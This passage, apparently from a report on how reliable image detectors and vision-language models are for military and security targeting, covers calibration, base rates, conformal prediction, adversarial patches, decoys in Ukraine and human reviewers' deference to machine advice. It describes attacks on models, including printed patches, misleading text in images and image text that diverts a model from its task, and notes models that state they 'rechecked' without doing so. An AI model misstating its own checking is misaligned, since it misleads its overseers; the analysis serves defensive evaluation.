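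Internal signals are still useful, particularly in combination. On LLaVA-1.5 13B's captions, position alone had an AUC of 0.83, and combining it with all seven methods raised this to 0.89. Methods that used only word probabilities were weaker on their own but added information to the rest. They detected invented objects that depended on the image about as well as methods with full access to the model's internal signals, which were better only at detecting language-based inventions.

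### A separate detector as a check

Another approach is to check a VLM's claims with a model that doesn't share its language biases. In *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026) query an open-vocabulary detector for each claimed object, using four phrasings. A real object should score well under all four, and the boxes should fall in the same place. The method takes the geometric mean of the wording and location scores, so scores of 0.9 and 0.1 combine to only 0.3.

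The check reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions with an invented object from 49.4% to 32.8%. On adversarial POPE, it raised average accuracy by 3.2 points across three collections of photographs. It improved captions less than HaloProbe did, but it doesn't need access to the VLM's internal signals, so it is more practical for an operator who uses a commercial model through a programming interface, which usually doesn't expose attention weights. However, a detector can make the same mistake as the VLM, as Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro did in the ORIC comparison. An operator would therefore need to test how often the detector and the VLM report the same absent objects before treating their agreement as confirmation.

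## Confidence scores, calibration and rare targets

Image models usually give confidence scores with their detections. A detector scores each box, and a VLM will add "90% sure" if the user asks. These scores often don't match the probability that the detection is correct, so people can't simply rely on the high scores and check the rest. Training can push scores too high, and even scores that were accurate in testing can be badly wrong where the object is rarer.

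### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if a share p of the answers it gives with confidence p are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

where Ŷ is the model's answer, Y is the correct answer and P̂ is the model's confidence. A finite test has few answers at any exact confidence, so researchers sort the answers into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

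ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total. Suppose a model makes 100 detections:

| Scores in the bin | Detections | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 20 | 0.25 | 6 (30%) | 0.05 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 30 | 0.60 | 15 (50%) | 0.10 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 50 | 0.90 | 35 (70%) | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.14. The largest gap is in the top bin, where people are most likely to act on the score. ECE does not show the direction of the error, which differs here because the model is slightly underconfident in the bottom bin and overconfident in the top bin.

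A low ECE does not make a score useful. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model that outputs the average probability every time is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. In the example, 56 of the 100 detections are correct, so giving every detection a score of 0.56 would bring the ECE to zero, but an analyst could not use that score to pick out the 44 errors. Some studies therefore also report an AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

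### Temperature scaling and why it can fail

Guo and colleagues found that the more accurate networks of 2017 were often worse calibrated than older ones. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, an older five-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.9%, while a 110-layer network had 16.5%. They argue that a large network eventually classifies almost every training picture correctly, and can then lower the loss only by raising its confidence. They do not claim that size itself causes the problem.

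The proposed remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by one number, T, before the softmax. With raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for tractor, lorry and tank, the ordinary softmax gives the tractor 67%. At T = 2 the scores become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the tractor gets 51%. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on labelled pictures held back from training. Temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

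Temperature scaling assumes that the held-back pictures come from the same distribution as those the model will process later. T corrects the average gap between confidence and accuracy on the held-back pictures. If accuracy later falls and the raw scores hardly change, the same T no longer corrects the gap. Ovadia and colleagues tested this with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. Temperature scaling kept ECE low for weak distortions, but ECE rose considerably as the distortion got stronger. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks worked better under strong distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Most methods still gave high confidence to pictures of an entirely different kind from the training set, which is consistent with the theorem about ReLU networks described above.

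Temperature scaling can make calibration worse than no correction. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) fitted a temperature to the confidence that a small VLM stated about clear photographs of food. The model stated a confidence of about 0.90 but was right 99% of the time, so the best T was 0.5, which raises confidence by squaring the odds. Odds of 9 to 1 (0.90) become 81 to 1 (0.99). On very dark versions of the photographs, the model still stated 0.87 but was right only 22% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The same temperature raised 0.87 to 0.98, and ECE rose from 0.650 to 0.756.

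### Calibration of object detectors

A classifier gives one answer per picture, but a detector can output any number of boxes, so testers need a rule for which ones are correct. They usually count a box as correct if it has the right class and an overlap of at least 0.5 with the marked object. The usual measure, detection ECE (D-ECE), replaces each bin's accuracy with its precision, the share of its boxes that are correct. Localisation-aware ECE (LaECE) compares confidence with precision multiplied by the average overlap of the correct boxes, so a high score on a badly placed box counts against the detector.

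Neither measure counts missed objects, because they have no box and so no score. A detector that finds 2 of 20 launchers and gives both a score of 1 has a D-ECE of zero. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) therefore reports calibration together with a measure that penalises missed objects, false detections and loosely placed boxes.

The score threshold can also change which detector looks best calibrated. Many studies count only boxes that score above 0.3, but one of the five detectors that Kuzucu and colleagues compared had the worst D-ECE at 0.3 and the best at 0.7. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) found that calibration error grew towards the edges of the picture and varied with the size of the box. Averages over all boxes hide such differences. Software that processes the network's output can change the scores too.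 In *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022), this processing changed Faster R-CNN's object scores from too low to too high, so a test has to use the scores that the operator will receive.

Kuzucu and colleagues corrected detectors' confidence scores with isotonic regression, which uses labelled pictures to learn what share of boxes at each score is correct and never maps a higher score to a lower value. Fitting it to separate pictures from COCO cut the calibration error (D-ECE) of a detector called D-DETR on COCO from 12.8 to 1.3 percentage points. Fitting it to a different photograph collection raised the error on COCO to 14.2 points.

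They also fitted calibrators to matching pictures and then changed the test pictures. The table gives a stricter error, in percentage points. This error compares each bin's average score directly with its average overlap, counting a false detection's overlap as zero.

| Test pictures | No correction | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 12.7 | 7.7 |
| COCO, artificially distorted | 14.6 | 10.7 |
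| Everyday objects from another collection | 16.4 | 17.2 |
| Cityscapes street scenes | 20.3 | 9.0 |
| Cityscapes, artificially distorted | 21.4 | 16.4 |
| Cityscapes with fog | 18.5 | 10.0 |

A correction can evidently work on images with fog or blur and still fail on photographs from a new source. Even where it works, it corrects averages more than individual scores. After correction, the best-calibrated detector in the study had an error of 6.7 points when measured by bin, but its individual scores still differed from the actual overlap by 19.3 points on average.

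Developers can try to make the correction depend on how unfamiliar the input is. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested calibrators of this kind on detectors that locate objects in three dimensions, and they gave better class scores than ordinary calibrators in almost all cases. Recalibrating with labelled pictures from the new setting would be more reliable, but a force that has just moved to a new region may have none. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in changed settings, describes recalibration without such pictures as difficult.

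Correct boxes are hard to define for very small targets. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied infrared drone images in which a person covers about 0.09% of the picture. A box placed two pixels too far to one side and one pixel too high has an overlap of 0.87 with the true box for a target of 32 by 96 pixels, but only 0.30 for one of 4 by 12. The usual overlap rule therefore counts many boxes on real people as false. A training method that used this rule to improve calibration made calibration worse at all three levels of contrast between people and background.

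Zhang and Su instead used a score that falls with the distance between the boxes, e^(−d/15.6) for boxes of equal size, where d is in pixels. By this new measure, training with the score gave lower calibration error than training with overlap, and accuracy was almost unchanged. But the measure is lenient. A score above 0.5 allows a distance of almost 11 pixels, so a box four pixels wide could count as correct without touching the person. That may be acceptable for deciding whether anyone is there, but not for choosing an aiming point.

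### Confidence that VLMs state in words

A user can get a confidence score from a VLM by reading the probability of the answer's tokens, if the provider makes it available, or by asking the model how sure it is. Either score can mislead on questions about absent objects. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) found token probabilities more overconfident for "yes" than for "no" on POPE questions about GQA pictures. *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes models that report an absent object with a stated confidence near 100%.

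In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison, though it covers reasoning and factual questions about pictures, not object presence. They asked models for an answer and a confidence. The table shows some of their results on MMMU-Pro (university-level questions), Visual SimpleQA (facts) and MathVista (mathematics).

| Model | Accuracy, MMMU-Pro | ECE, MMMU-Pro | ECE, Visual SimpleQA | ECE, MathVista |
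|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7% | 0.047 | 0.085 | 0.242 |
| o4-mini | 68.7% | 0.174 | 0.069 | 0.388 |
| o1 | 70.4% | 0.245 | 0.145 | 0.474 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 0.321 | 0.275 | 0.485 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 53.8% | 0.392 | 0.371 | 0.466 |

GPT-4.1 was 65% accurate on MMMU-Pro, and its results imply an average stated confidence of about 97% if it was overconfident in every bin. OpenAI's o3 was much better calibrated than o1 although the two were similarly accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine calibration. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to o3's training to work with images while it reasons. But o3 was far less well calibrated on MathVista, so good calibration on one kind of question doesn't guarantee it on another. All of these models are now at least a generation old.

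Ferdous compared stated confidence with token probability in the same answers. The average stated confidence of the small model Qwen2-VL-2B stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, from clear pictures to nearly black ones. With strong glare, token probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.69 for stated confidence. With strong motion blur, the figures were 0.96 and 0.57. Each condition had only 100 pictures, however, and the model made just 13 errors with glare and 7 with blur. The differences on clear pictures were larger but are even weaker evidence, because the model made only one error there. In severe darkness, where the model made 78 errors, token probability was also a poor guide, with an AUC of 0.62. Ferdous recommends testing picture quality before the model processes the picture, which seems sensible for cameras that operate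 at night.

Training can lower ECE, but the new confidence scores may still have little connection with how likely a particular answer is to be correct. Zhao and colleagues add a chosen amount of random noise to the object in a question and train the model to state a matching confidence, from 100% for no added noise to 0% for the maximum. They report better calibration on POPE and another test of hallucination. However, the training labels are based on the amount of noise, and the model doesn't necessarily identify objects labeled "50%" half the time.

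Another method, *VL-Calibration* (2026), trains a model to state separate confidences for what it sees in the picture and for its reasoning. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested models trained this way, using mostly mathematics problems. The larger model had a fairly low expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.081. When they blocked a model's access to everything it had written about the problem, its confidence did not fall. The smaller trained model used phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" in 57% of its answers, but its confidence did not consistently drop after them.

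Yang and colleagues conclude that a model can achieve a low expected calibration error (ECE) by learning roughly how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty. The blocking test is inconclusive because the model still had the picture and could have based its confidence on that. The results are a good reason not to treat a model's statement "I rechecked the image and I'm 90% sure" as evidence that it rechecked the image.

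### Why most detections of a rare object can be wrong

Even a detector with excellent test results will produce mostly false detections if the object is rare enough. Let r be the recall, f the false-positive rate and b the base rate, which is the share of examined cases that contain the object. Of all cases, a share r·b are correct detections and a share f·(1 − b) are false ones, so

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

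Suppose a model with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 are launchers. It detects 18 launchers and falsely reports about 100 of the other 9,980 vehicles as launchers, so its precision is 18 / 118, or about 15%. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 17%, because nearly all the errors come from the many ordinary vehicles. To reach 50% precision, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.18%, and to reach 90%, to about 0.02%.

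A buyer would also find it hard to verify a rate that low. If a test on n independent ordinary vehicles produces no false detections, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.02% would take about 15,000 vehicles without an error, and they would need to look like the vehicles in the area of use. The detector tests described earlier used roughly 1,000 photographs per set.

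### What a score means at a different base rate

The same arithmetic applies to individual scores. Odds make it simpler: a probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so 0.9 is 9 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an object is present equal the base-rate odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often targets produce that score than non-targets do. If targets and non-targets each look the same in the new place as in the old one, the likelihood ratio stays the same and only the base-rate odds change:

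new odds = old odds × [b_new / (1 − b_new)] / [b_old / (1 − b_old)]

Suppose developers calibrate a detector on vehicle pictures, half of which show launchers, so that a score of 0.9 is correct 90% of the time. An operator then uses it where 1% of vehicles are launchers. The base-rate odds fall from 1:1 to 1:99, so a detection scored 0.9 now has odds of 9:99 of being correct, a probability of about 8%, but the detector still displays 0.9. A detection there would need a score of 0.99 to be right half the time and about 0.999 to be right 90% of the time.

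The students' lawsuit over the Kenwood alert alleges a 90% probability of a gun. If that figure came from a test in which half the pictures showed guns, the probability in a school, where guns are far rarer, would be much lower.

The correction requires two base rates that may be hard to determine. A detector's training includes huge numbers of image regions without an object, so the proportion of training pictures that show a launcher may not be the right old base rate. The new base rate is usually an estimate, and the result depends heavily on it. If 0.1% of the vehicles are launchers instead of 1%, the 8% falls to 0.9%. The assumption about appearance can also fail. If the new area has many tractors with irrigation pipes and the old pictures had none, non-targets will get high scores more often, and even 8% will be too high. In a US Air Force test, discussed below with other military accuracy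 figures, a target recogniser reportedly combined high confidence with poor accuracy.

### When a probability is high enough to act

Suppose p is the correct probability that a target is present, C_FP is the cost of acting on a false positive and C_FN is the cost of failing to act on a real target. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C_FP, and not acting has an expected cost of p·C_FN. If correct decisions cost nothing, acting is better when

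p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If wrongly striking a farmer's tractor is nine times as bad as missing a launcher, the probability that the object is a launcher must exceed 90% to justify a strike. A probability of 8% would be enough only if missing the launcher were more than 11 times as bad as hitting the tractor. The required probability depends on the action as much as on the object. Forwarding a picture to a reviewer takes perhaps a few seconds of their attention, so a probability well under 1% could justify it, but that would be far too low for sending armed police.

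Choosing a threshold implies a judgment about how bad each kind of error is, even if nobody writes it down. A threshold of 0.5 on a calibrated score treats a false positive and a missed target as equally bad. If a school keeps a gun detector's default threshold, the vendor has made that judgment for the school. The vendor may lose a contract over a missed gun, while a student bears most of the harm from a false alarm, so their preferred thresholds could differ widely. A military commander faces a similar imbalance between the risk to friendly troops and the risk to people near the target. The risk to people near the target also varies with how many are present, so no fixed threshold can be right for every strike. The formula can't determine whether one harm may be traded against the other at all.

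### Repeated frames

If video frames were independent, a detection confirmed in three frames would be much more likely to be correct than one from a single frame. In the example with a 1% base rate, each score of 0.9 multiplies the odds by 9, so the probability that the target is real would rise from 8% after one frame to 45% after two and 88% after three.

But successive frames from a drone are nearly identical. If the shadow of a hedge resembles a launcher in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. A second high score is therefore almost as likely without a launcher as with one, so it multiplies the odds by little more than 1, and the probability stays near 8% even after three thousand frames. Software that treats every frame as independent evidence would reach near-certainty within a fraction of a second of video.

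Repeated images help rule out random errors, such as sensor noise that lasts a single frame. Ruling out an error caused by a shadow or a misleading background requires an image in which the shadow or background looks different, such as one taken from another angle, at another time of day or by radar.

### Abstention and conformal prediction

A detection system can abstain from deciding and pass the image to a person. Let p be the probability that the target is real, and let C_R, C_FN and C_FP be the penalties assigned to a review, a missed target and a false strike. If the reviewer is always right, a review is better than ignoring the detection when p > C_R / C_FN, and better than acting on it when p < 1 − C_R / C_FP. With penalties of 1, 10 and 90 respectively, the system should send a detection to the reviewer whenever p is between 10% and about 99%. Reviewers do make mistakes, so real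 limits would depend on how often they catch errors.

Abstention works only if wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than right ones. Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence would be nearly useless for this, because it was almost the same for every picture. If confidence stays high while accuracy collapses, as it did in the dark photographs, the system won't abstain where people most need it to.

Conformal prediction turns abstention into a formal procedure with a guarantee. In its basic form for classifiers, it outputs a set of possible classes, and it works as follows:

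1. Developers take n labelled pictures that the model did not train on and record, for each one, 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct class.
2. They choose an acceptable error rate α, sort the recorded numbers from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the cut-off q.
3. For a new picture, the software outputs every class with a probability of at least 1 − q.

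With 99 pictures and α = 10%, q is the 90th number. If q is 0.7, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 30%. A picture with probabilities of 50% for tank, 35% for lorry and 15% for tractor gives the set "tank or lorry", which an operator can treat as an abstention. The set will contain the correct class at least 90% of the time on average, however badly calibrated the model is.

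Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) extend a related method to detectors in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*. The method limits an average loss chosen by the user, such as the share of objects missed, and handles two successive tasks because a detector does more than classify. They emphasise that the guarantee holds for datasets of any size and requires no prior knowledge of the model or the data's distribution.

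The basic guarantee requires the old and new pictures to be exchangeable, as if someone had shuffled them together before setting some aside for calibration. A new region or camera breaks this condition. The guarantee also applies only to the average over all pictures, so users can easily read too much into it. In the example with 10,000 vehicles, the sets could omit "launcher" for all 20 launchers and still be correct for 99.8% of the vehicles.

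Developers can instead calibrate on launchers alone, which protects recall for that class. They need at least 9 labelled launchers for a 90% guarantee and at least 99 for a 99% guarantee. With fewer, the procedure has to include "launcher" in every set. The guarantee limits how often the model misses launchers, but not how often it reports other vehicles as launchers. The detector in the earlier example had a recall of 90%, yet about 85% of its detections were false. The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which cannot be expected to hold against an opponent who changes what the camera records, for instance by building decoys.

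## Decoys and patterns made to cause false detections

An opponent can also cause detection errors on purpose. The simplest tool is a decoy, such as an inflatable tank, which looks like the target to both people and models. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that a model detects as an object, although a person sees only coloured paper. Camouflage instead aims to make a model or an observer miss an object that is present.

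An analyst who looks at the picture will probably reject a patch but may well accept a decoy. Under the convention for detectors described earlier, both cause spurious detections if the detector has no class for balloons or posters.

### Printed patterns that detectors report as objects

In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) used software to design 60 patches, each meant to make one of three detectors report one of ten everyday objects, such as a person or a suitcase. Twenty volunteers then took 1,011 phone pictures of the printed patches, each about 25 cm across, in public places from various distances and angles. A patch counted as successful if it produced a box with a score above 0.3.

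| Detector | Reports the chosen object, patch inserted by software | Reports the chosen object, printed patch | Reports any object, all printed patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 38% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 17% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 31% |

The first two columns cover only patches tested on the detector they were designed for. Their effect on other detectors varied. For example, printed patches designed for Faster R-CNN made RetinaNet report the chosen object in 5% of pictures, and SSD in none.

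The last column probably overstates the danger. Detectors often reported round patches as kites or umbrellas and square ones as televisions or books, so shape and bright colours evidently mattered. The volunteers did not photograph plain coloured discs for comparison, so it is unclear how many of these detections the patterns themselves caused. An opponent who wants a detector to report a tank would care more about how often detectors reported the chosen object.

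Patches designed for Faster R-CNN caused false detections of the chosen object in 15% of the pictures where they filled less than a tenth of the frame. They did so in every picture where they filled more, but there were only 11 of these.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, had much more success with 60 cm posters designed to make the detector YOLOv3 report a stop sign. On a cloudy day, the posters worked in over 98% of video frames at 5 to 10 metres, even from 60 degrees to the side. From directly in front, they worked in over 80% of frames at up to 25 metres. On a sunny day, success fell rapidly beyond 15 metres, which the researchers attribute to reflections. In driving tests at up to 30 km/h, the posters worked in 63% to 81% of frames. When the researchers ran other detectors on the outdoor videos, three reported a stop sign in about half of the frames, but SSD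 did so in only 8%.

These posters may have been partly decoys. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reproduced the design in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* and described a pattern at the design's centre that resembles a stop sign. Some patches in *APRICOT* also contained shapes that looked like apples.

Neither experiment tested views from a drone. With the same lens, a poster 500 metres away would have to measure 12 metres to fill as much of the picture as a 60 cm poster at 25 metres. A zoom lens would reduce the size needed, but whoever puts up the poster doesn't choose the drone's lens. Distance also limits patches that hide people. All those tested in *DOEPatch* (2023) failed at 8 to 10 metres, where they looked small and blurred.

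### How a system's memory changes the odds

A pattern's effect also depends on how the software handles successive detections. Wang and colleagues tested patterns designed to hide road signs on four recent car models. Only 2 of 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern worked, both on the same car. The original studies had reported an average success rate of 52% on unfamiliar detectors.

One likely reason is that three of the four cars remember signs. The researchers showed each of these cars a sign for as little as one second and then hid it for a minute, but the car still registered the sign when it drove past the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, a pattern has to work at every stage of the approach. To create a false sign, it has to work only once. If a pattern has a chance x of working at each of m independent stages, then

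- chance of hiding a sign = x^m
- chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − x)^m

With x = 50% and five stages, these chances are 3% and 97%. Wang and colleagues used tests of printed patterns on ordinary detectors to calculate that the false stop sign would succeed 88% of the time against the detector it was designed for and 64% of the time against six others. They did not test false signs on the cars.

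Military tracking software could require detections in several frames before reporting an object, as SAM 3 does. Suppose a patch fools a detector in 30% of frames. If the frames were independent, software that required one detection in five frames would report the object 83% of the time, and software that required three would report it 16% of the time. Consecutive video frames are similar, so the real difference would be smaller. A convincing inflatable tank would pass either rule because it looks like a tank in every frame.

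### Misleading words in a picture

VLMs can also treat writing in a picture as evidence of what the picture shows. If someone paints "rocket launcher" on a tarpaulin, a person will probably find the label odd, but a model may report a launcher. Researchers demonstrated this kind of error in CLIP in 2021, and later work linked it to how CLIP's image encoder mixes written and visual concepts, according to *QuISE* (2026).

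*Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark called SCAM, which tested 99 vision-language models and found that misleading text in images lowered accuracy by 26% on average. Text added by software had about the same effect as real handwriting. The 26% figure is a loss of accuracy, so it doesn't measure how often a model would report a weapon that isn't there. Another project, SceneTAP, used a language model to plan wording and positions that would look natural in the scene, and its text misled leading models in physical settings too.

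Newer models also appear to give too much weight to misleading spoken words. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports tests on videos with a misleading voice added and the pictures unchanged. The share of answers that matched the false information rose from 10% to 43% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 14% to 61% for Qwen3-Omni-30B.

Text in an image can also act as an instruction to a model. *QuISE* describes experiments in which such text diverted a model from its task. So an analyst who asks a VLM to list the vehicles in a drone image can't assume that the model will follow only the analyst's prompt.

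### Decoys and altered vehicles in Ukraine

Both sides in the war in Ukraine use decoys, but there is little public evidence of how image models respond to them. The Ukrainian steel company Metinvest announced in August 2023 that it had supplied 250 replica guns and radars, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen*. The newspaper also repeats a 2024 claim by Ukraine's then air force chief that Russian missiles had hit dummy Patriot air-defence systems and dummy aircraft. If he was right, the dummies deceived the Russian targeting process, but the mistake could have been made by an analyst, a model or both.

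Russia uses inflatable aircraft, tanks and air-defence systems from Chinese manufacturers, according to El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026). Some of the replica aircraft cost a few hundred dollars. The manufacturers advertise models that imitate the heat and radio emissions of real equipment, as well as shelters that give off heat as if real equipment were inside. The newspaper cites no tests of these sales claims.

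Some newer decoys may be aimed at image models. In November 2026, UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* described roadside positions with uniformed dummies and mock machine guns. UNN says the dummies are probably meant to fool Ukraine's Hornet drones, which reportedly identify targets by machine vision, but that there is no reliable data on whether the dummies work. Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases to attract missiles, according to RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*.

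The clearest official statement about automated recognition concerns missed objects. In 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres placed on an aircraft's wings made it hard for many computer vision models to identify. She was in a good position to know, but the published remark includes no model name or error rate.

Experts disagree about the black-and-white stripes that appeared on Russian lorries in 2026. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy and Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas told RFE/RL that the stripes could impair detection because they make the lorries look unlike the training pictures. Ukrainian analysts cited in УНИАН's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* call the idea practically pointless, because naval "dazzle" paint was designed to confuse optical rangefinders. This is a fair objection to the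 historical comparison, but it does not address the point about training pictures. Defence Express, a Ukrainian military outlet quoted in Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, says stripes would hardly put off a human operator, who might not even see them through a thermal camera.

Camouflage could also lead to false detections indirectly. If developers retrain a detector to recognise military lorries in any paint, it may start to report civilian lorries as well. De Cubber made a similar point about a detector trained on military buses: "you wouldn't want it to generalize the detection to school buses."

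### Defences and their limits

A second sensor gives the opponent another property to fake. A poster that looks like a lorry to a camera does not have a warm engine, and it reflects radar differently from a lorry. If a patch fooled a camera system 30% of the time and a thermal system 5% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would fool both 1.5% of the time. A heated inflatable might fool both, so their agreement would add much less confidence that the target was real.

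Software can also check whether a detection is physically plausible. With a reliable estimate of distance, it can calculate an object's height, which for small angles is roughly the distance multiplied by the angle the object fills in radians. A "person" detected 10 metres away who fills 0.025 radians would be only 25 cm tall, about the size of an *APRICOT* patch. A second view from another angle can reveal that a painted aircraft is flat, but a full-size inflatable would pass both checks.

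Watching a site over time may show that an apparent tank never moves and has left no tracks. But real tanks also stay parked for long periods, and an opponent can move a light decoy overnight.

Adversarial training means adding deceptive pictures with correct labels to the training set. Braunegg and colleagues tried something similar. They used software to insert patches into pictures, then trained a detector on them to recognise patches as well as ordinary objects. The detector found about 98% of the printed patches, with an average precision of 94%. But a detector trained on patches of random noise did almost as well, which suggests that bright colours and strong textures were enough to reveal the patches. The researchers acknowledge that an opponent could respond with more muted patterns. Every test picture contained a patch, so precision would be lower in ordinary footage.

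The researchers also tested methods that need no examples of patches. In one, a network trained to compress and reconstruct ordinary photographs flagged the regions it reconstructed badly. This separated patches from other regions fairly well, but it also flagged foliage, which is a serious drawback for a drone searching woodland. Neither approach is designed to detect an inflatable tank, which can look ordinary.

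Developers have to keep retraining a classifier for as long as the opponent keeps changing the patterns. Humphreys expects them to need thousands of pictures of striped vehicles to retrain it, after which the opponent could simply repaint the vehicles.

### Wasted munitions and fire on civilians

Decoys can waste munitions whether or not image models are involved. In Euromaidan Press' *Russians discover Ukraine uses decoy drones, just like them* (2025), two Ukrainian military sources said that their side's decoy drones draw Russian fire and use up single-use interceptors. Their account comes from one side in the war and concerns air defence, but the same reasoning applies to ground targets. A Hornet drone costs $6,000, according to RFE/RL. If a replica aircraft costs $300, the decoys cost less than the drones they waste as long as more than one in twenty draws a Hornet. Decoys can be useful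 even when nobody fires at them, because analysts have to spend time checking them.

An image model could make this problem worse by searching more footage and flagging more decoys than people would have noticed, but none of the reports from Ukraine measures this effect. The evidence for printed patches is weaker still, because the experiments used everyday objects at short range, and the most successful patterns usually depended on access to the detector or a similar one. The experiments show that an opponent could create false detections, but not that an opponent could reliably make a military drone detect a tank that isn't there.

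An opponent could endanger civilians by putting a decoy next to homes or causing a model to detect a civilian vehicle as a military one. RFE/RL reports that Ukrainian drones have destroyed lorries on roads that civilians also use, and the dummy positions that UNN describes stand beside roads in occupied territory. A decoy there could endanger passing civilians even if nobody intended it to. Neither outlet reports a case in which a decoy or pattern led to a strike on civilians.

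A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology programme, told RFE/RL that a human authorises every drone strike. The operator of a Hornet drone reportedly selects an object, which software may have flagged, and the drone then completes the attack. An operator with a clear picture would have a good chance of recognising a patch on a civilian lorry, but much less chance of realising that a realistic decoy beside the lorry was fake.

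## Experiments on people who check machine detections

Armed forces and vendors usually answer worries about false detections by citing human oversight, as the Brave1 spokesman did when he said that a human authorises every drone strike. To catch a false detection before it causes harm, the reviewer must see the error in the image and keep to that judgement when the machine's output contradicts it. In several experiments, people often deferred to machine advice that was no better than chance.

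### What a good reviewer can remove

The detector in the launcher example above correctly reports 18 launchers and wrongly reports about 100 other vehicles as launchers. A reviewer who rejects 80% of the false detections and accepts 95% of the true ones leaves about 20 false detections and 17 true ones. The table compares this result with some alternatives.

| Who decides | Launchers accepted (of 20) | Other vehicles accepted | Share of accepted vehicles that are launchers |
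|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone, looking at all 10,000 vehicles | 19 | 1,996 | 1% |
| Detector alone | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| Detector, then reviewer | 17 | 20 | 46% |
| Detector, then reviewer who rejects only 40% of its false detections | 17 | 60 | 22% |

The detector and reviewer together (third row) are far more precise than either alone, and they lose only one or two launchers. But more than half of the vehicles the reviewer approves are still not launchers. To reach 90% precision, the reviewer would have to reject about 98% of the false detections.

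The third row also assumes that the detector's false detections are no harder to reject than other vehicles. This is unlikely, because they are the 1% of ordinary vehicles that the detector rated most like launchers, and some will look like launchers to a person too. If a reviewer rejects 80% of ordinary vehicles in a test but only 40% of the false detections, 60 false detections remain, as in the last row.

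Correlated errors also weaken a second review. If two reviewers each reject 80 of 100 false detections and their errors are independent, an average of 4 will get past both. But if 20 of the detections look convincing to anyone and the other 80 are obvious mistakes, both reviewers will accept the same 20, so the second review won't catch any that the first missed.

### Random advice in simulated drone strikes

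Reviewers can also repeat a machine's errors because they defer to it. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, first with 135 students and then with 423 online volunteers. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Each picture had a tick for enemies or a tilde for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say which mark it had carried.

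A robot then gave its opinion, and the participant answered again before either firing a missile or withdrawing. The robot disagreed with the participant's first answer in half of the rounds, regardless of who was right. It had described itself as fallible, and participants never learned which answers were correct. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

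| | Students | Online volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

These reversals include corrections of wrong answers. The share of *correct* first answers that participants reversed, x, follows roughly from the other figures. If a is the share of first answers that were correct, then

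final accuracy − reversal rate = a(1 − 2x)

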